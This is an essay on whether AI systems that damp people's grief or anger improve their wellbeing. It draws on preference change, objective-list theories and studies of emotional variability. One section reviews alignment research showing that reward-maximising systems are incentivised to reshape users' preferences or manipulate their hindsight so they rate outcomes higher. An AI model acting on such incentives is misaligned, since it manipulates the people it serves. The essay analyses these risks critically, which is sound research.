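Tomas's wife has died, and a clinic offers him a treatment that makes grief milder. Before the treatment begins, a researcher asks him to rate two ways of spending the coming months, one with his grief left alone and one with it reduced. After three months of treatment, the researcher asks again.

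| Who is judging | Grief left alone | Grief damped | What the ratings favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas before treatment | 6 | 3 | Leaving it alone, by 3 points |
| Tomas after treatment | 2 | 7 | Damping it, by 5 points |

Tomas should not have the treatment if we score by his earlier ratings, but he should if we score by his later ones. He needn't be confused either time. Before the treatment, he may think that grieving is the last thing he can do for his wife, and afterwards that he was only making himself ill.

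Averaging the two sets of ratings with equal weight gives 4 for leaving the grief alone and 5 for damping it, so damping scores higher. It scores lower if the earlier ratings get more than five-eighths of the weight, and the ratings don't determine what the weight should be. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same to Tomas before and after a treatment that changes how strongly he feels things.

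A worse problem is that the treated Tomas exists only if the clinic treats him. If the clinic leaves him alone, he will rate his situation 6, and if it treats him, he will rate it 7. A system that scores each future by the rating of the person who ends up living in it would treat him, although he objected. It would do the same if the treatment only made him easier to please.

Perhaps the best judge is Tomas some months after the treatment has stopped, when he has lived with damped grief but is no longer being treated. If his ratings go back to 6 and 3, he approved of the treatment only while he was under it, which is a good reason to distrust that approval.

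If they stay at 2 and 7, the result is harder to interpret. Tomas may have learned that he can remember his wife without falling apart. Or the treatment may have left him with lasting emotional blunting, so that he no longer sees what he would have lost. Or his grief may have softened with time, as it would have without treatment. The researcher could check for blunting by finding out whether he still feels other things strongly, such as delight in a grandchild, and check the effect of time by asking untreated bereaved people the same questions.

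Even then, Tomas is comparing the months he remembers with how he imagines they would have gone undamped. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, people also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they were unsure at first. Conversely, if stopping the treatment brings the grief back all at once, his low ratings may express anger about stopping.

Rejection in hindsight is therefore more informative than approval. If Tomas rejects the treatment after months of living with its benefits, and the way it ended doesn't explain why, his rejection should count heavily. Hindsight is safer as an occasional check than as the objective, because a system rewarded for favourable hindsight could gain by influencing how Tomas looks back on the treatment.

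### Adaptation or growth

The treated Tomas may have an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit the options or treatment he was given. The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox still has no grapes, but he no longer wants them, so a preference-based score would show an improvement.

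The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied this worry to poverty and oppression. People who have had very little for a long time may learn to want very little, but it would be wrong to conclude that they need nothing more. A call-centre agent who no longer minds abuse after a year of calming breaks is in a milder version of the same position, and an employer who asked only whether the agent was getting what he wanted would find nothing to fix.

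However, preferences often change, and many of these changes are growth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who learn about the world, reflect on what they care about, or practise an art in order to appreciate it better. Older adults tend to care more about close relationships than young people do. If we distrusted every preference that had adjusted to circumstances, we would have to distrust the preferences of someone who has made peace with a disability, or of a divorced man who no longer wants revenge.

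Elster separated changes that happen behind a person's back from changes the person sets out to make. By that test, Tomas's case looks better if he asked for the treatment because he wanted to mind less, and worse if someone added it to his phone without telling him. The test is helpful but incomplete. A woman might pass it by deliberately training herself to want less because her husband punishes her for wanting more, while the ordinary changes in what a child wants while growing up would fail it because the child didn't plan them.

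How the change came about seems to be what matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose moral judgements shift while they are giving feedback to an AI system. A developer should follow some of these shifts and perhaps ignore others, and telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. Tomas's four ratings don't contain that information, since they would be the same if the treatment had been a year of conversations with a wise friend.

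### Reward functions that the system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model for training a system by reward. This model consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed function that assigns a reward to each step. They add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for a step depends on θ, and the system's actions can change θ. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

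In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates this at −100. If the system does it anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at +100. No course of action is best by both his current and his later reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call any such case normatively ambiguous. Tomas's case is ambiguous in the same way.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table applies each to a simplified, ten-week version of Tomas's case. He starts with his earlier ratings, a week of damping gives him the later ones, and a week without damping restores the earlier ones. In the formulas, r(θ, a) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to a week of action *a*, and θ₀, θₜ and θₙ are the person's states at the start, in week *t* and at the end.

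| Objective | What the system maximises | Result for Tomas | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, aₜ) | Damp (66 against 60) | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Σ r(θₙ, aₜ) | Damp (70 against 60) | Ignores objections that the person no longer holds |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, aₜ) | Leave alone (60 against 30) | Can lock in a person's early wishes |
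| Natural shifts | Ratings by the states he would have been in without the system | Leave alone (60 against 30) | Can't help people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided his states develop as they would have without the system | Leave alone | May allow very little |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, aₜ) for the current week only | Leave alone, but keep damping if he is already treated | Misses delayed harm |
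| Privileged reward | Ratings by one state that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Needs a judgement about which state is correct |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no possible state rates below doing nothing | Leave alone | May permit only inaction |

The real-time total of 66 comes from one week at 3, while Tomas still has his earlier ratings, and nine weeks at 7. Damping first comes out ahead in the fifth week, when its total reaches 31 against 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple model with two cognitive states, the second of which is permanent. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always cause the move to the second state if it can achieve a higher long-run average reward there than in the first.

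Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a high rating today but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Similarly, if the treatment takes a year to blunt Tomas's other emotions, a ten-week score will miss the damage.

Trusting the earlier self is risky, because a system that ignores later preferences can still have reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that scores everything by this ambition persuades him to become one. He then hates the life, rating it −10 at every step, but the system goes on encouraging him because it still uses his earlier preferences. The "initial" ratings may also come after treatment has begun. If the designer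 first asks Tomas for his ratings after a course of treatment, the initial ratings are 2 and 7, and the system will keep him damped even if he later starts to object.

ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows the system to influence someone only if every version of that person agrees that the result is at least as good as having no system. The system could help Tomas sleep if he wants that before and after, but the rule wouldn't allow the damping, because the earlier Tomas rates it 3 points a week below being left alone. However, the rule gives each possible self a veto, so it would also block a treatment for addiction if the addicted self preferred to stay addicted.

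Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use. They also argue that the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective, because the same numbers can describe a case where the influence is welcome. Their examples are deliberately tiny and assume that the designer already knows how the person would rate everything in every state. Real designers know far less, but the assumption strengthens the conclusion, because the person's selves still disagree even when the designer knows all their ratings.

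### Proposals that go beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Micah Carroll, conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People build preferences out of reasons and values, and a rating leaves the reasons out. Tomas's 6 might combine loyalty to his wife, a fear of forgetting her and a belief that grief passes sooner if he doesn't fight it. If we knew this, we could ask which part the treatment changed. The change looks like learning if he now has better evidence about how grief passes, but it may not be if he has simply stopped caring about loyalty. Some options may also be so different that he neither prefers one nor finds them equally good, and a form that requires two numbers hides this.

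Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI assistant should meet the standards expected of a good human assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what Tomas values. When a choice is hard, it would help him make an informed decision without claiming to know the best answer, and it would let his values develop without manipulating them. This is sensible guidance, but it isn't an account of what is good for Tomas, so a designer who needs to score his wellbeing still has to find one. It also relies on a distinction between acceptable and manipulative change, which they expect society to work out collectively.

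Later work has tried to make that distinction more precise. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values in a structured form, so that a change someone would endorse on reflection can be distinguished from one caused by pressure or manipulation. They describe this programme as still mostly theoretical. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations rather than one user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and a changing environment.

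Kanwal and Tran respond most directly to Carroll and colleagues. They think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They also think influence is normal and unavoidable, so designers should limit it. In their mathematical sketch, a system tries to improve a person's wellbeing within several constraints. It mustn't create lasting conflict between short-term wants and deeper values, or make factual errors worse. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. At the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied when they look back on what happened.

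That last constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because the treated Tomas would pass it easily. Ruling out the treatment therefore takes a separate limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's preferences with those the person would have had under a baseline, and they cap both the total difference over time and the difference at any one moment. If we measure the difference by adding up the changes in Tomas's two ratings, the treatment moves him 8 points, 4 on each. Any cap below 8 on the difference at one moment would rule out the full effect, however slowly it came on. Kanwal and Tran describe this cap as a limit on speed, but their formula limits distance from the baseline.

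Much then depends on the baseline. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor, and for Tomas the equivalent might be a good bereavement counsellor. The system could then change him about as much as a counsellor would. If the baseline is no intervention, the cap protects him from manipulation but may keep him close to a course that is harming him. They accept this limitation for cases such as addiction, and it would also apply to a widower who has stopped eating.

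## Wellbeing as a list of goods, and whether strong emotion belongs on it

Tomas, the widower whose clinic offers to make his grief milder, might be content with the treatment and still have lost something. This is hard to explain on a preference-based account if he no longer wants what he lost. An objective-list account can easily explain it, because on that account some things are good for him whether or not he wants or enjoys them. But someone has to decide what goes on the list, including whether the capacity for strong emotion does.

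### What the lists contain

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, suggests that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and that the bad things might include being betrayed, manipulated or deceived. A desire theorist can agree that deception is usually bad for people, since most of them don't want it. But a desire theorist thinks deceiving Ruth is bad for her because she doesn't want to be deceived, while a list theorist thinks she has reason not to want it because it is bad for her. So on a list like Parfit's, the false story about the payroll software harms her even if she wouldn't mind being deceived.

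One reason to prefer a list of goods to a desire theory is that people can have bizarre desires. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who most wants to count the blades of grass in lawns. Parfit adds that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but still prefers to count grass. If the mathematics would be better for him, then even an informed preference doesn't settle what is good for a person. Some desire theorists accept that counting grass is best for him.

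Philosophers' lists of the goods that make up wellbeing vary. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, lists friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He doubts that pleasure belongs on the list, since it seldom satisfies anyone for long. Neither philosopher includes strong emotion as a separate good.

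Martha Nussbaum includes emotion on her list, but the list is meant to set out what a just society owes everyone. Its entries are capabilities, or things a person is able to do and to be, and a just society must bring everyone above a minimum level of each. In *The Central Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) declines to offer a complete account of the quality of life, so a designer who uses her list to define wellbeing is using it for more than she claims it covers.

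### Whether a list is arbitrary

Critics ask why these things are on the list and others aren't. Fletcher replies that hedonists have the same problem, because they can't say much about why pleasure is good for us. He also describes a test in which we imagine two people with the same goods, give one of them something extra, and see whether that person now seems better off. If so, the extra thing may belong on the list, unless an existing item already covers it or it only seems valuable because it is useful.

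To test whether strong emotion belongs on the list, we could compare two women who have the same friends, knowledge and pleasures. Only one of them can feel grief or fury. Many people would say that the woman who can feel them is better off. But it's hard to be sure that everything else is the same, because we may doubt that the other woman loves her friends as much.

Perfectionists try to explain the list by appealing to human nature. On their view, knowledge is good for us because acquiring it develops our nature. Aristotle argued that the good for human beings lies in doing well what is characteristic of them, which he took to be exercising reason. Thomas Hurka is a modern perfectionist, and Reichlin counts the legal philosopher John Finnis as another.

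If wellbeing consists in developing characteristically human capacities, as perfectionists hold, strong emotion would easily qualify, since grief and anger are thoroughly human. Hooker (2024), in *Fittingness and well-being*, points out that greed and envy are characteristically human too, and argues that a capacity can be characteristic of humans without its development benefiting anyone. He adds that perfectionists have no convincing explanation of why pain is bad for us.

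Reichlin looks for a principle that doesn't need a theory of human nature. He puts something on the list if it meets five conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it.
- The satisfaction it brings lasts.
- People who haven't noticed its benefits can come to appreciate them.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Friendship qualifies as a good, but revenge doesn't, because its satisfaction is brief. Reichlin treats people's desires as evidence that a thing is good, not as what makes it good, so he isn't returning to a desire theory.

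Reichlin's conditions improve on bare intuition because researchers could check most of them. But they don't separate what is good in itself from what is merely useful. Running water seems to meet all five, yet nobody would list it beside friendship as good in itself. He therefore needs a further reason to treat his six goods differently from water.

Grief fails the conditions because hardly anyone wants it. The general capacity to be moved, by joy as well as by loss, comes closer to meeting them, since most people want to feel love and delight. Studies of people who feel less can help show whether people miss this capacity when it fades.

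### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose a man has a devoted wife, a distinguished career and a great deal of knowledge, and none of it means anything to him. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks an account of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage the person at all. This objection matters for damping because emotional blunting could leave someone in roughly this man's position.

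Fletcher answers that everything on his list already involves a positive attitude. Friendship requires affection, and achievement requires an aim the person cares about. So the man has fewer of the goods than he appears to. Reichlin relies on a prediction that most people who experience the goods will come to value them. He admits that a few may not, but insists that the goods are still good for them. Fletcher's answer is more helpful here, since the blunted man has already experienced these things and still feels nothing.

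A hybrid account builds the person's response into the definition of wellbeing. Parfit suggests that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty may have no value for someone who takes no pleasure in them, and that pleasure in many other things may have no value either. On this view, a person benefits from both having a real good and strongly wanting it. Parfit compares this combination to a whole worth more than the sum of its parts.

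Hybrid accounts make blunting look much worse. If a treatment halves the delight Tomas takes in his grandchildren, he loses some pleasure. If relationships and pleasure are separate items on the list, his relationships with them may keep their value. On a hybrid account, those relationships also do him less good because he enjoys them less. The same could happen to his work, his reading and everything else he cares about.

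### Fitting emotions

Whether an emotion is worth protecting may depend on what it is about. An emotion is fitting if its object merits it, as a real danger merits fear. Hooker illustrates the difference between a fitting emotion and a useful one with a demon who will torture us unless we admire him. Admiration would save us from torture, but the fitting response is contempt, since he doesn't deserve to be admired.

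Ruth's anger at her manager is fitting if he docked her pay on purpose, but not if the payroll software made a mistake. Fit also comes in degrees, so an hour of fury over a lost day's pay is more fitting than a year of it.

Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet have proposed that wellbeing consists entirely of fitting happiness. Hooker objects with a story about Amir, who lived three hundred years ago on the other side of the world from his sister Nur. She wrote to him that she had a happy family and many friends. In fact she was lonely, poor and miserable, but Amir never found out, and her supposed good fortune gave him great joy. His joy didn't fit her real life, yet it seems to have been good for him.

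Rossi and Tappolet allow that unfitting feelings can contribute to wellbeing because they are pleasant. Hooker thinks this concession removes most of the force of their view, and he seems right. A list theorist can still hold that lying to Ruth harms her, by counting her relief as a benefit and the deception as a separate and perhaps larger harm.

### Emotion as a good in itself

The most direct way to protect strong emotion is to list it as a good in its own right. Aeon's *Why reading Martha C Nussbaum's philosophy is pure pleasure* summarises the fifth of Nussbaum's ten capabilities as the ability to form healthy attachments, to love, to grieve and to feel justified anger. A paraphrase on the website Changing Minds adds freedom from fear and anxiety. A system that eased someone's panic attacks might therefore strengthen this capability.

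Nussbaum lists the capability to grieve, which a person can have without grieving. She borrows an example from Amartya Sen about two people who aren't eating, one because he is fasting and the other because he is starving. Only the first could eat if he chose to. Similarly, Tomas might suppress his grief for an afternoon to get through the funeral, while another widower can no longer grieve at all. They look equally calm at the graveside, but only Tomas is still able to grieve.

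An off switch might not permanently preserve Tomas's ability to feel strong emotion. Nussbaum notes that people can lose an ability if they have no opportunity to use it. If Tomas left the treatment on for years, he might switch it off and find that little of the ability had returned.

None of this proves that feeling an emotion is good in itself. Teresa Bruno-Niño, whose argument Hooker discusses, uses an example to try to show that it is. Cocoa has just finished a beautiful drawing. She might feel happily proud, she might be glad that the drawing exists but feel nothing about having made it, or she might just get a pleasant sensation. Bruno-Niño thinks Cocoa is better off if she is proud, because pride is the response that fits what she has done. Hooker finds the argument powerful but suggests that joyful pride may be a richer experience than the alternatives, in which case its pleasantness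 could explain the whole difference.

Grief is a clearer test because no one can attribute its value to pleasantness. If Tomas is better off grieving for his wife than feeling nothing, that must be partly because grief fits his loss, or because it contributes to some other good in his life. But its pain still counts against it. And even if fitting grief is good in itself, more of it isn't always better, since nobody would benefit from having another bereavement to grieve over. A designer who accepted the argument should protect people's ability to respond to what happens to them, and shouldn't reward a system for the number of fitting emotions it records.

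### Emotion as part of love

Strong emotion might also matter because it is part of other goods. Hooker says that a deep personal relationship requires two people to know each other well and to have strong, lasting affection for each other. He also thinks that such a relationship benefits us less, or perhaps not at all, if the other person doesn't merit our affection. Reichlin observes that friendship can mean sharing a friend's suffering, and that this sharing can improve our lives even when it isn't pleasant.

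If Tomas had been unable to feel anything when his wife fell ill, we would doubt that he loved her in the ordinary way. Anger may be similarly connected to self-respect, one of Fletcher's goods. Someone who never minds being cheated may not think she deserves better.

However, love is mostly a disposition to feel, and it can persist through an afternoon without feeling. Tomas doesn't stop loving his wife when he falls asleep or takes a sedative. So the argument is strong against lasting blunting but weak against suppressing any single spike. It also permits much damping of emotions that have little to do with anyone the person cares about, such as an operator's distress at a stranger's abuse.

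### Emotion as a source of knowledge

Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, describe how emotions can show people what they value. A woman who envies a colleague's publications discovers that she cares about publishing, and a man may not know how much something meant to him until he grieves for it. Emotions also inform other people. Tomas's family learn from his grief what his wife meant to him, and a bystander learns from how they treat him which kinds of grief the family considers acceptable. Curry and Cercas Curry add that emotions move people to act, as when anger at an unfair promotion leads someone to complain.

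SoftVoice mainly interferes with what other people can learn from someone's emotions. If a caller is furious because the company has overcharged him three times, SoftVoice may make the company slower to notice that something is wrong.

This argument is a better reason to keep the beginning of an emotion than the rest of it. Ruth may need a flash of anger to notice that her manager has wronged her and that she minds. She probably doesn't need the whole hour at −7 to find that out, although some of it may help her to act. A system could also tell her that her pay is short. But it couldn't easily tell her how much she cares, and calming her down would remove some of the evidence.

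### Whether a machine can judge an emotion

Curry and Cercas Curry conclude that conversational AI should not try to regulate people's emotions at all. Their argument begins with four ways in which an emotion can go wrong:

- It can be unfitting, like fear when there is no danger.
- It can be unreasonable even though it fits. Someone who is terrified of tsunamis because he thinks they cause genetic mutations is right to fear them, but for a bad reason.
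- It can be imprudent, like showing anger at a man with a gun.
- It can be morally objectionable, as pleasure in another person's pain arguably is.

Both pleasant and painful emotions can fail in these ways. You may be proud of your nephew's maths marks when in fact he cheated, while your anger at an injustice may be entirely reasonable. So sorting emotions into positive and negative isn't enough to decide which ones to soothe. A good friend also considers the person, and might encourage the anger of someone who never stands up for himself or calm the pride of someone who tends towards arrogance.

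Curry and Cercas Curry argue that a machine can't make these judgements because it doesn't understand the emotion. They add that no one can hold it responsible if it soothes the wrong emotion. They fear that systems which calm people indiscriminately will promote a happiness that is merely the absence of unpleasant emotions.

They are right that soothing someone requires judging their emotion, and a system rewarded for lowering a stress score would skip that judgement. Their claim that no machine could make it is weaker. To judge whether Ruth's anger is reasonable, one mostly needs to know whether her manager approved the leave and who changed her pay. A system with access to the leave and pay records could find this out without having been angry. It would still find it hard to judge what her anger means to her or what kind of person she is. This limits how well a given system judges, which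 designers can test.

The point about responsibility applies however capable the system is. Curry and Cercas Curry acknowledge that validating emotions may help in psychotherapy and education. This weakens the case for a complete ban, because a therapeutic chatbot needs to judge emotions at least as well as any other chatbot. It suggests the narrower conclusion that a system shouldn't soothe an emotion unless there is good evidence that it can tell when soothing is appropriate, and a person or company is responsible for its mistakes.

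### The case for a calm life

The Stoics, a school of philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome, would have rejected the assumption that a good life needs grief and anger. They thought virtue was the only thing good in itself. In their view, health, money and even the survival of one's family are worth pursuing, but losing them doesn't make a life go badly, and they thought grief and anger rest on the mistaken belief that it does. Epictetus advised parents to remind themselves, when kissing a child, that the child is mortal.

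They thought a wise person would still feel joy at what is truly good and be wary of what is truly bad. They also thought that calm people could still act. Seneca argues in *On Anger* that a good man whose father is attacked will defend him because he ought to, and doesn't need rage to do it. By the same reasoning, Ruth could go to the payroll office because the company owes her the money.

Seneca's point weakens the claim that people need anger to act. But a list theorist can't easily accept the Stoic view of grief. If Tomas's marriage was good for him in itself, he has lost something that matters, and grief is a fitting response. Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, agrees with the Stoics that emotions are judgements about what matters. But she treats people and things beyond our control as truly important, so on her view grief can be correct.

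Buddhists argue for calm on different grounds. They teach that suffering comes from craving, including the wish that changing things would stay the same. One early text compares pain to an arrow, and the distress an untrained person adds to the pain to a second arrow. Buddhists aim for equanimity, which they cultivate together with kindness, compassion and joy in other people's good fortune. Their commentators warn against confusing equanimity with indifference, which can look the same from outside.

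If people can become calm while still loving others and seeing clearly, a life with few emotional spikes may lack nothing on Fletcher's or Reichlin's list. This seriously challenges the view that strong emotion is essential. It offers less support to a damping system, because Stoics and Buddhists reach calm by changing what they believe and want, usually through years of practice. A video that slows Ruth's breathing calms her without changing her beliefs or desires, so a Stoic would say she is as mistaken as before about what matters.

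### Weighing the goods

People who agree on a list of goods may still disagree about damping strong emotion, because they also need a rule for combining the goods. Suppose we score someone's life from 0 to 10 on each good, and damping raises pleasure from 5 to 8 but lowers relationships from 7 to 6, understanding from 7 to 5, and emotional capacity from 7 to 2.

| Rule | Without damping | With damping | What the rule assumes |
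|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 26 | 21 | A point of one good makes up for a lost point of any other |
| Add them, counting pleasure three times | 36 | 37 | A point of pleasure makes up for three lost points elsewhere |
| Take the lowest score | 5 | 2 | No amount of one good makes up for a shortage of another |
| Add them, leaving out emotional capacity | 19 | 19 | Emotion matters only through the other goods |

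If pleasure counts *w* times as much as each other good, the totals are 5*w* + 21 without damping and 8*w* + 13 with it. Damping therefore gives the higher total when pleasure counts more than about 2.7 times as much as each other good. Parfit repeats a story that Sigmund Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric, which would mean he gave pleasure a low weight. Reichlin allows different people to rank the goods differently, so we could let each person choose the weights. But Tomas might choose different weights after treatment, and the designer would again have to decide whether to ask him before or after it.

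The lowest-score rule avoids the weights but ignores every score except the lowest. It would rate a life scoring 5, 10, 10 and 10 no better than one scoring 5 on everything. It also assumes that a 5 for pleasure is comparable with a 5 for understanding. Nussbaum rejects such comparisons because she holds that a single scale distorts goods that differ in quality. Her minimum levels suggest another rule, under which damping is acceptable only if each good stays above its own minimum. If the minimum for emotional capacity were 4, this treatment would fail, though the designer would still have to justify choosing 4.

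If emotional capacity is left off the list, the totals are equal, and so are the lowest scores, at 5 each. The case against damping in this example therefore depends entirely on listing emotion as a separate good. If emotion matters only as part of love or as a source of knowledge, the lower scores for relationships and understanding already include the damage, and a separate entry would count it twice.

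The result also depends on how the person feels without damping. If constant panic or despair put their pleasure score at 1, and damping would still raise it to 8, the equal-weight total would be 22 without damping and 21 with it, while the lowest score would rise from 1 to 2. The total would slightly favour leaving the emotions alone, but the lowest-score rule would favour damping. Anyone who made flourishing the target of an AI system would have to choose between such rules, and the choice could decide whether a desperate person gets relief.

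## What studies find when emotions are reduced or hidden

A designer who rewards an AI system for keeping people's feelings steady assumes that steadiness is good for them. People with steadier feelings tend to be better off, but mostly because they also feel better on average. When people hide their emotions, reinterpret them or lose the capacity for them, the effects vary with the method and the person.

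### Steady feelings and wellbeing

To study how feelings fluctuate, psychologists usually prompt people on their phones several times a day to rate, say, how angry they feel from 0 to 100. A person's variability is the standard deviation of those ratings. Houben, Van den Noortgate and Kuppens (2015) pooled such studies in a meta-analysis, *The relation between short-term emotion dynamics and psychological well-being*, and found that people whose feelings varied more and jumped more from one rating to the next tended to have lower wellbeing.

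Neuroticism, the tendency to experience unpleasant emotions often and strongly, was weakly associated with variability in negative feelings. *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels* (Wenzel, Ringwald and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.18 across 61 results. Squaring 0.18 gives about 0.03, so differences in neuroticism account for about 3 percent of the differences in variability.

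Houben and colleagues also found lower wellbeing in people with more inertia, meaning that their feelings persist from one rating to the next. A damping system could therefore have mixed results, because smoothing feelings can reduce variability, which is associated with better wellbeing, while increasing inertia. Suppose a system sets Ruth's feelings each hour to the average of what she would have felt in that hour and the hour before. If her undamped feelings were unrelated from hour to hour, their variance would halve, but the correlation between one hour and the next would rise from 0 to 0.5.

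Both associations could simply reflect how good or bad people feel on average. Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues tested this in *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information* (2019) by combining 15 studies with 1,777 participants, from healthy people to psychiatric patients. They calculated 16 measures from each person's ratings, including average positive feeling, average negative feeling, variability and inertia, and checked how well these predicted life satisfaction, symptoms of depression and symptoms of borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable emotions and relationships.

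The table shows the share of the differences between people that each of three statistical models predicted. Dejonckheere and colleagues tested each model on people whose data they had not used to fit it, so adding a useless measure can make a model's predictions worse.

| Outcome | Averages only | Averages and variability | Best selection from all 16 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
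| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

How much a person's feelings vary predicts almost nothing about their life satisfaction or depression beyond what their average feelings predict. Variability does help predict borderline symptoms, but partly because one of the questionnaires includes direct questions about unstable emotions.

If life satisfaction is the outcome that matters, the pooled data give a designer little reason to set *k* above zero for the general population in the formula mean − *k* × variance, which penalizes instability.

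*Positive Affect Dynamics* (2025), a review, claims by contrast that measures of fluctuation predict health better than static measures do. The review also covers physical health, which Dejonckheere and colleagues didn't test, so both could be right about different outcomes. For life satisfaction and depression, though, their direct comparison is stronger evidence than the review's general claim.

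### Why the average limits the variance

The average and variability of emotion ratings are hard to separate because rating scales have a minimum and a maximum. If Ruth's anger averages 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, every rating must be 0, so the variance is also 0. If her average is 2, she can occasionally be furious, but most of her ratings must be close to 0.

The limit is easy to work out. Every rating *x* lies between 0 and 100, so *x*(100 − *x*) can't be negative, and *x*² is therefore at most 100*x*. Averaging over all the ratings, the mean of the squares is at most 100*M*, where *M* is the mean rating. The variance is the mean of the squares minus *M*², so

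variance ≤ M × (100 − M)

On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings with a mean of 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50, but the limit is 30 for a mean of 10 and only 14 for a mean of 2. Most healthy people report little anger or sadness most of the time, so their ratings are near the bottom of the scale and can't vary much. When someone becomes more unhappy, their ratings rise and usually vary more, even if nothing else about their emotional life has changed.

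In *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues (2018) propose dividing a person's standard deviation by the largest one possible given their mean. Suppose Ruth's anger has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 12, and a colleague's has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 18. The colleague's anger looks 50 percent more variable. But the largest possible standard deviations are 30 for Ruth and about 46 for the colleague, so each person's is about 40 percent of its maximum. When Mestdagh and colleagues applied this correction to data on borderline patients, they found that the patients' greater variability in negative emotions might be entirely due to a higher average. The pooled data of Dejonckheere and colleagues suggest otherwise, because variability was still associated with borderline symptoms after they accounted for the averages.

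Researchers have also disagreed about whether neurotic people's negative emotions vary more. Kalokerinos, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroticism may not reflect emotional variability*, found a medium-sized association between neuroticism and variability in negative emotion, but it disappeared when they applied Mestdagh and colleagues' correction. They concluded that neurotic people have more intense negative emotions but not more variable ones.

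Nina Mader and colleagues at Leipzig University (2023) disagreed. They pointed out that someone who answers 0 on two days may feel better on one than the other, but the scale can't record the difference. Their statistical model allows for feelings beyond the ends of the scale and estimates the average and variability together. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Neuroticism Amplifies Negative Emotions and Mood Fluctuations*, they applied it to 13 datasets with 2,518 people and found that neurotic people's emotions do vary more.

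Wenzel and colleagues then proposed a way to reconcile the two findings. They measured affect balance, which compares positive feelings with negative ones, so scores don't bunch up at one end of the scale. Across 14 datasets with 2,389 people, the moods of those high in neuroticism varied more than other people's when they felt good but less when they felt bad. One interpretation is that neurotic people lose a good mood easily and get stuck in a bad one. If so, a system that stabilised their mood when they felt bad would make the problem worse.

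Some apparent spikes may also come from how people use rating scales. Henninger (2025), in *Affect dynamics or response bias?*, analysed ratings from 1,254 people and found more measured variability among those who habitually choose extreme answers. If two operators felt the same about a call, but only one tended to choose extreme answers, only that operator could appear to need damping.

### Why imposing calm is different

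Making someone's feelings steadier might not improve their wellbeing, even if emotional variability predicted it perfectly. Dejonckheere and colleagues measured both over the same period and say that their results don't establish causes.

People's circumstances could explain both how steady their feelings are and how good they say their lives are. Suppose Dan has a secure job and a healthy family, while his colleague Ruth is fighting over her pay and caring for a sick parent. Dan will probably report steadier feelings and a better life. A system that made Ruth's ratings look like Dan's would not settle her pay dispute or make her parent well.

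A system can also reduce the swings in someone's feelings without improving the average, which is the better predictor. If it halves every departure from Ruth's usual level, her ups and downs shrink but her average may barely change. Naturally steady people tend to have a better average already. Studies of natural variability therefore can't settle whether imposed steadiness helps, but an experiment that randomly assigned people to a damping system for several months could.

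The evidence is mixed on whether steady pleasure is a good sign. *A Change Would Do You Good…or Would It?* reports that adolescent girls whose positive emotions varied more had more depressive symptoms at the start of the study. Variability in their negative emotions was no longer associated with these symptoms once the researchers accounted for the average level of those emotions. But *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* reports that people whose positive feelings persisted more from moment to moment also had more depressive symptoms, as well as lower self-esteem. A designer can't conclude from these findings that a system should hold joy steady or make it fluctuate.

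### A varied emotional life

Some psychologists think people benefit from feeling many different emotions. Quoidbach, Gruber and colleagues (2014), in *Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem*, borrowed a formula that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

emodiversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

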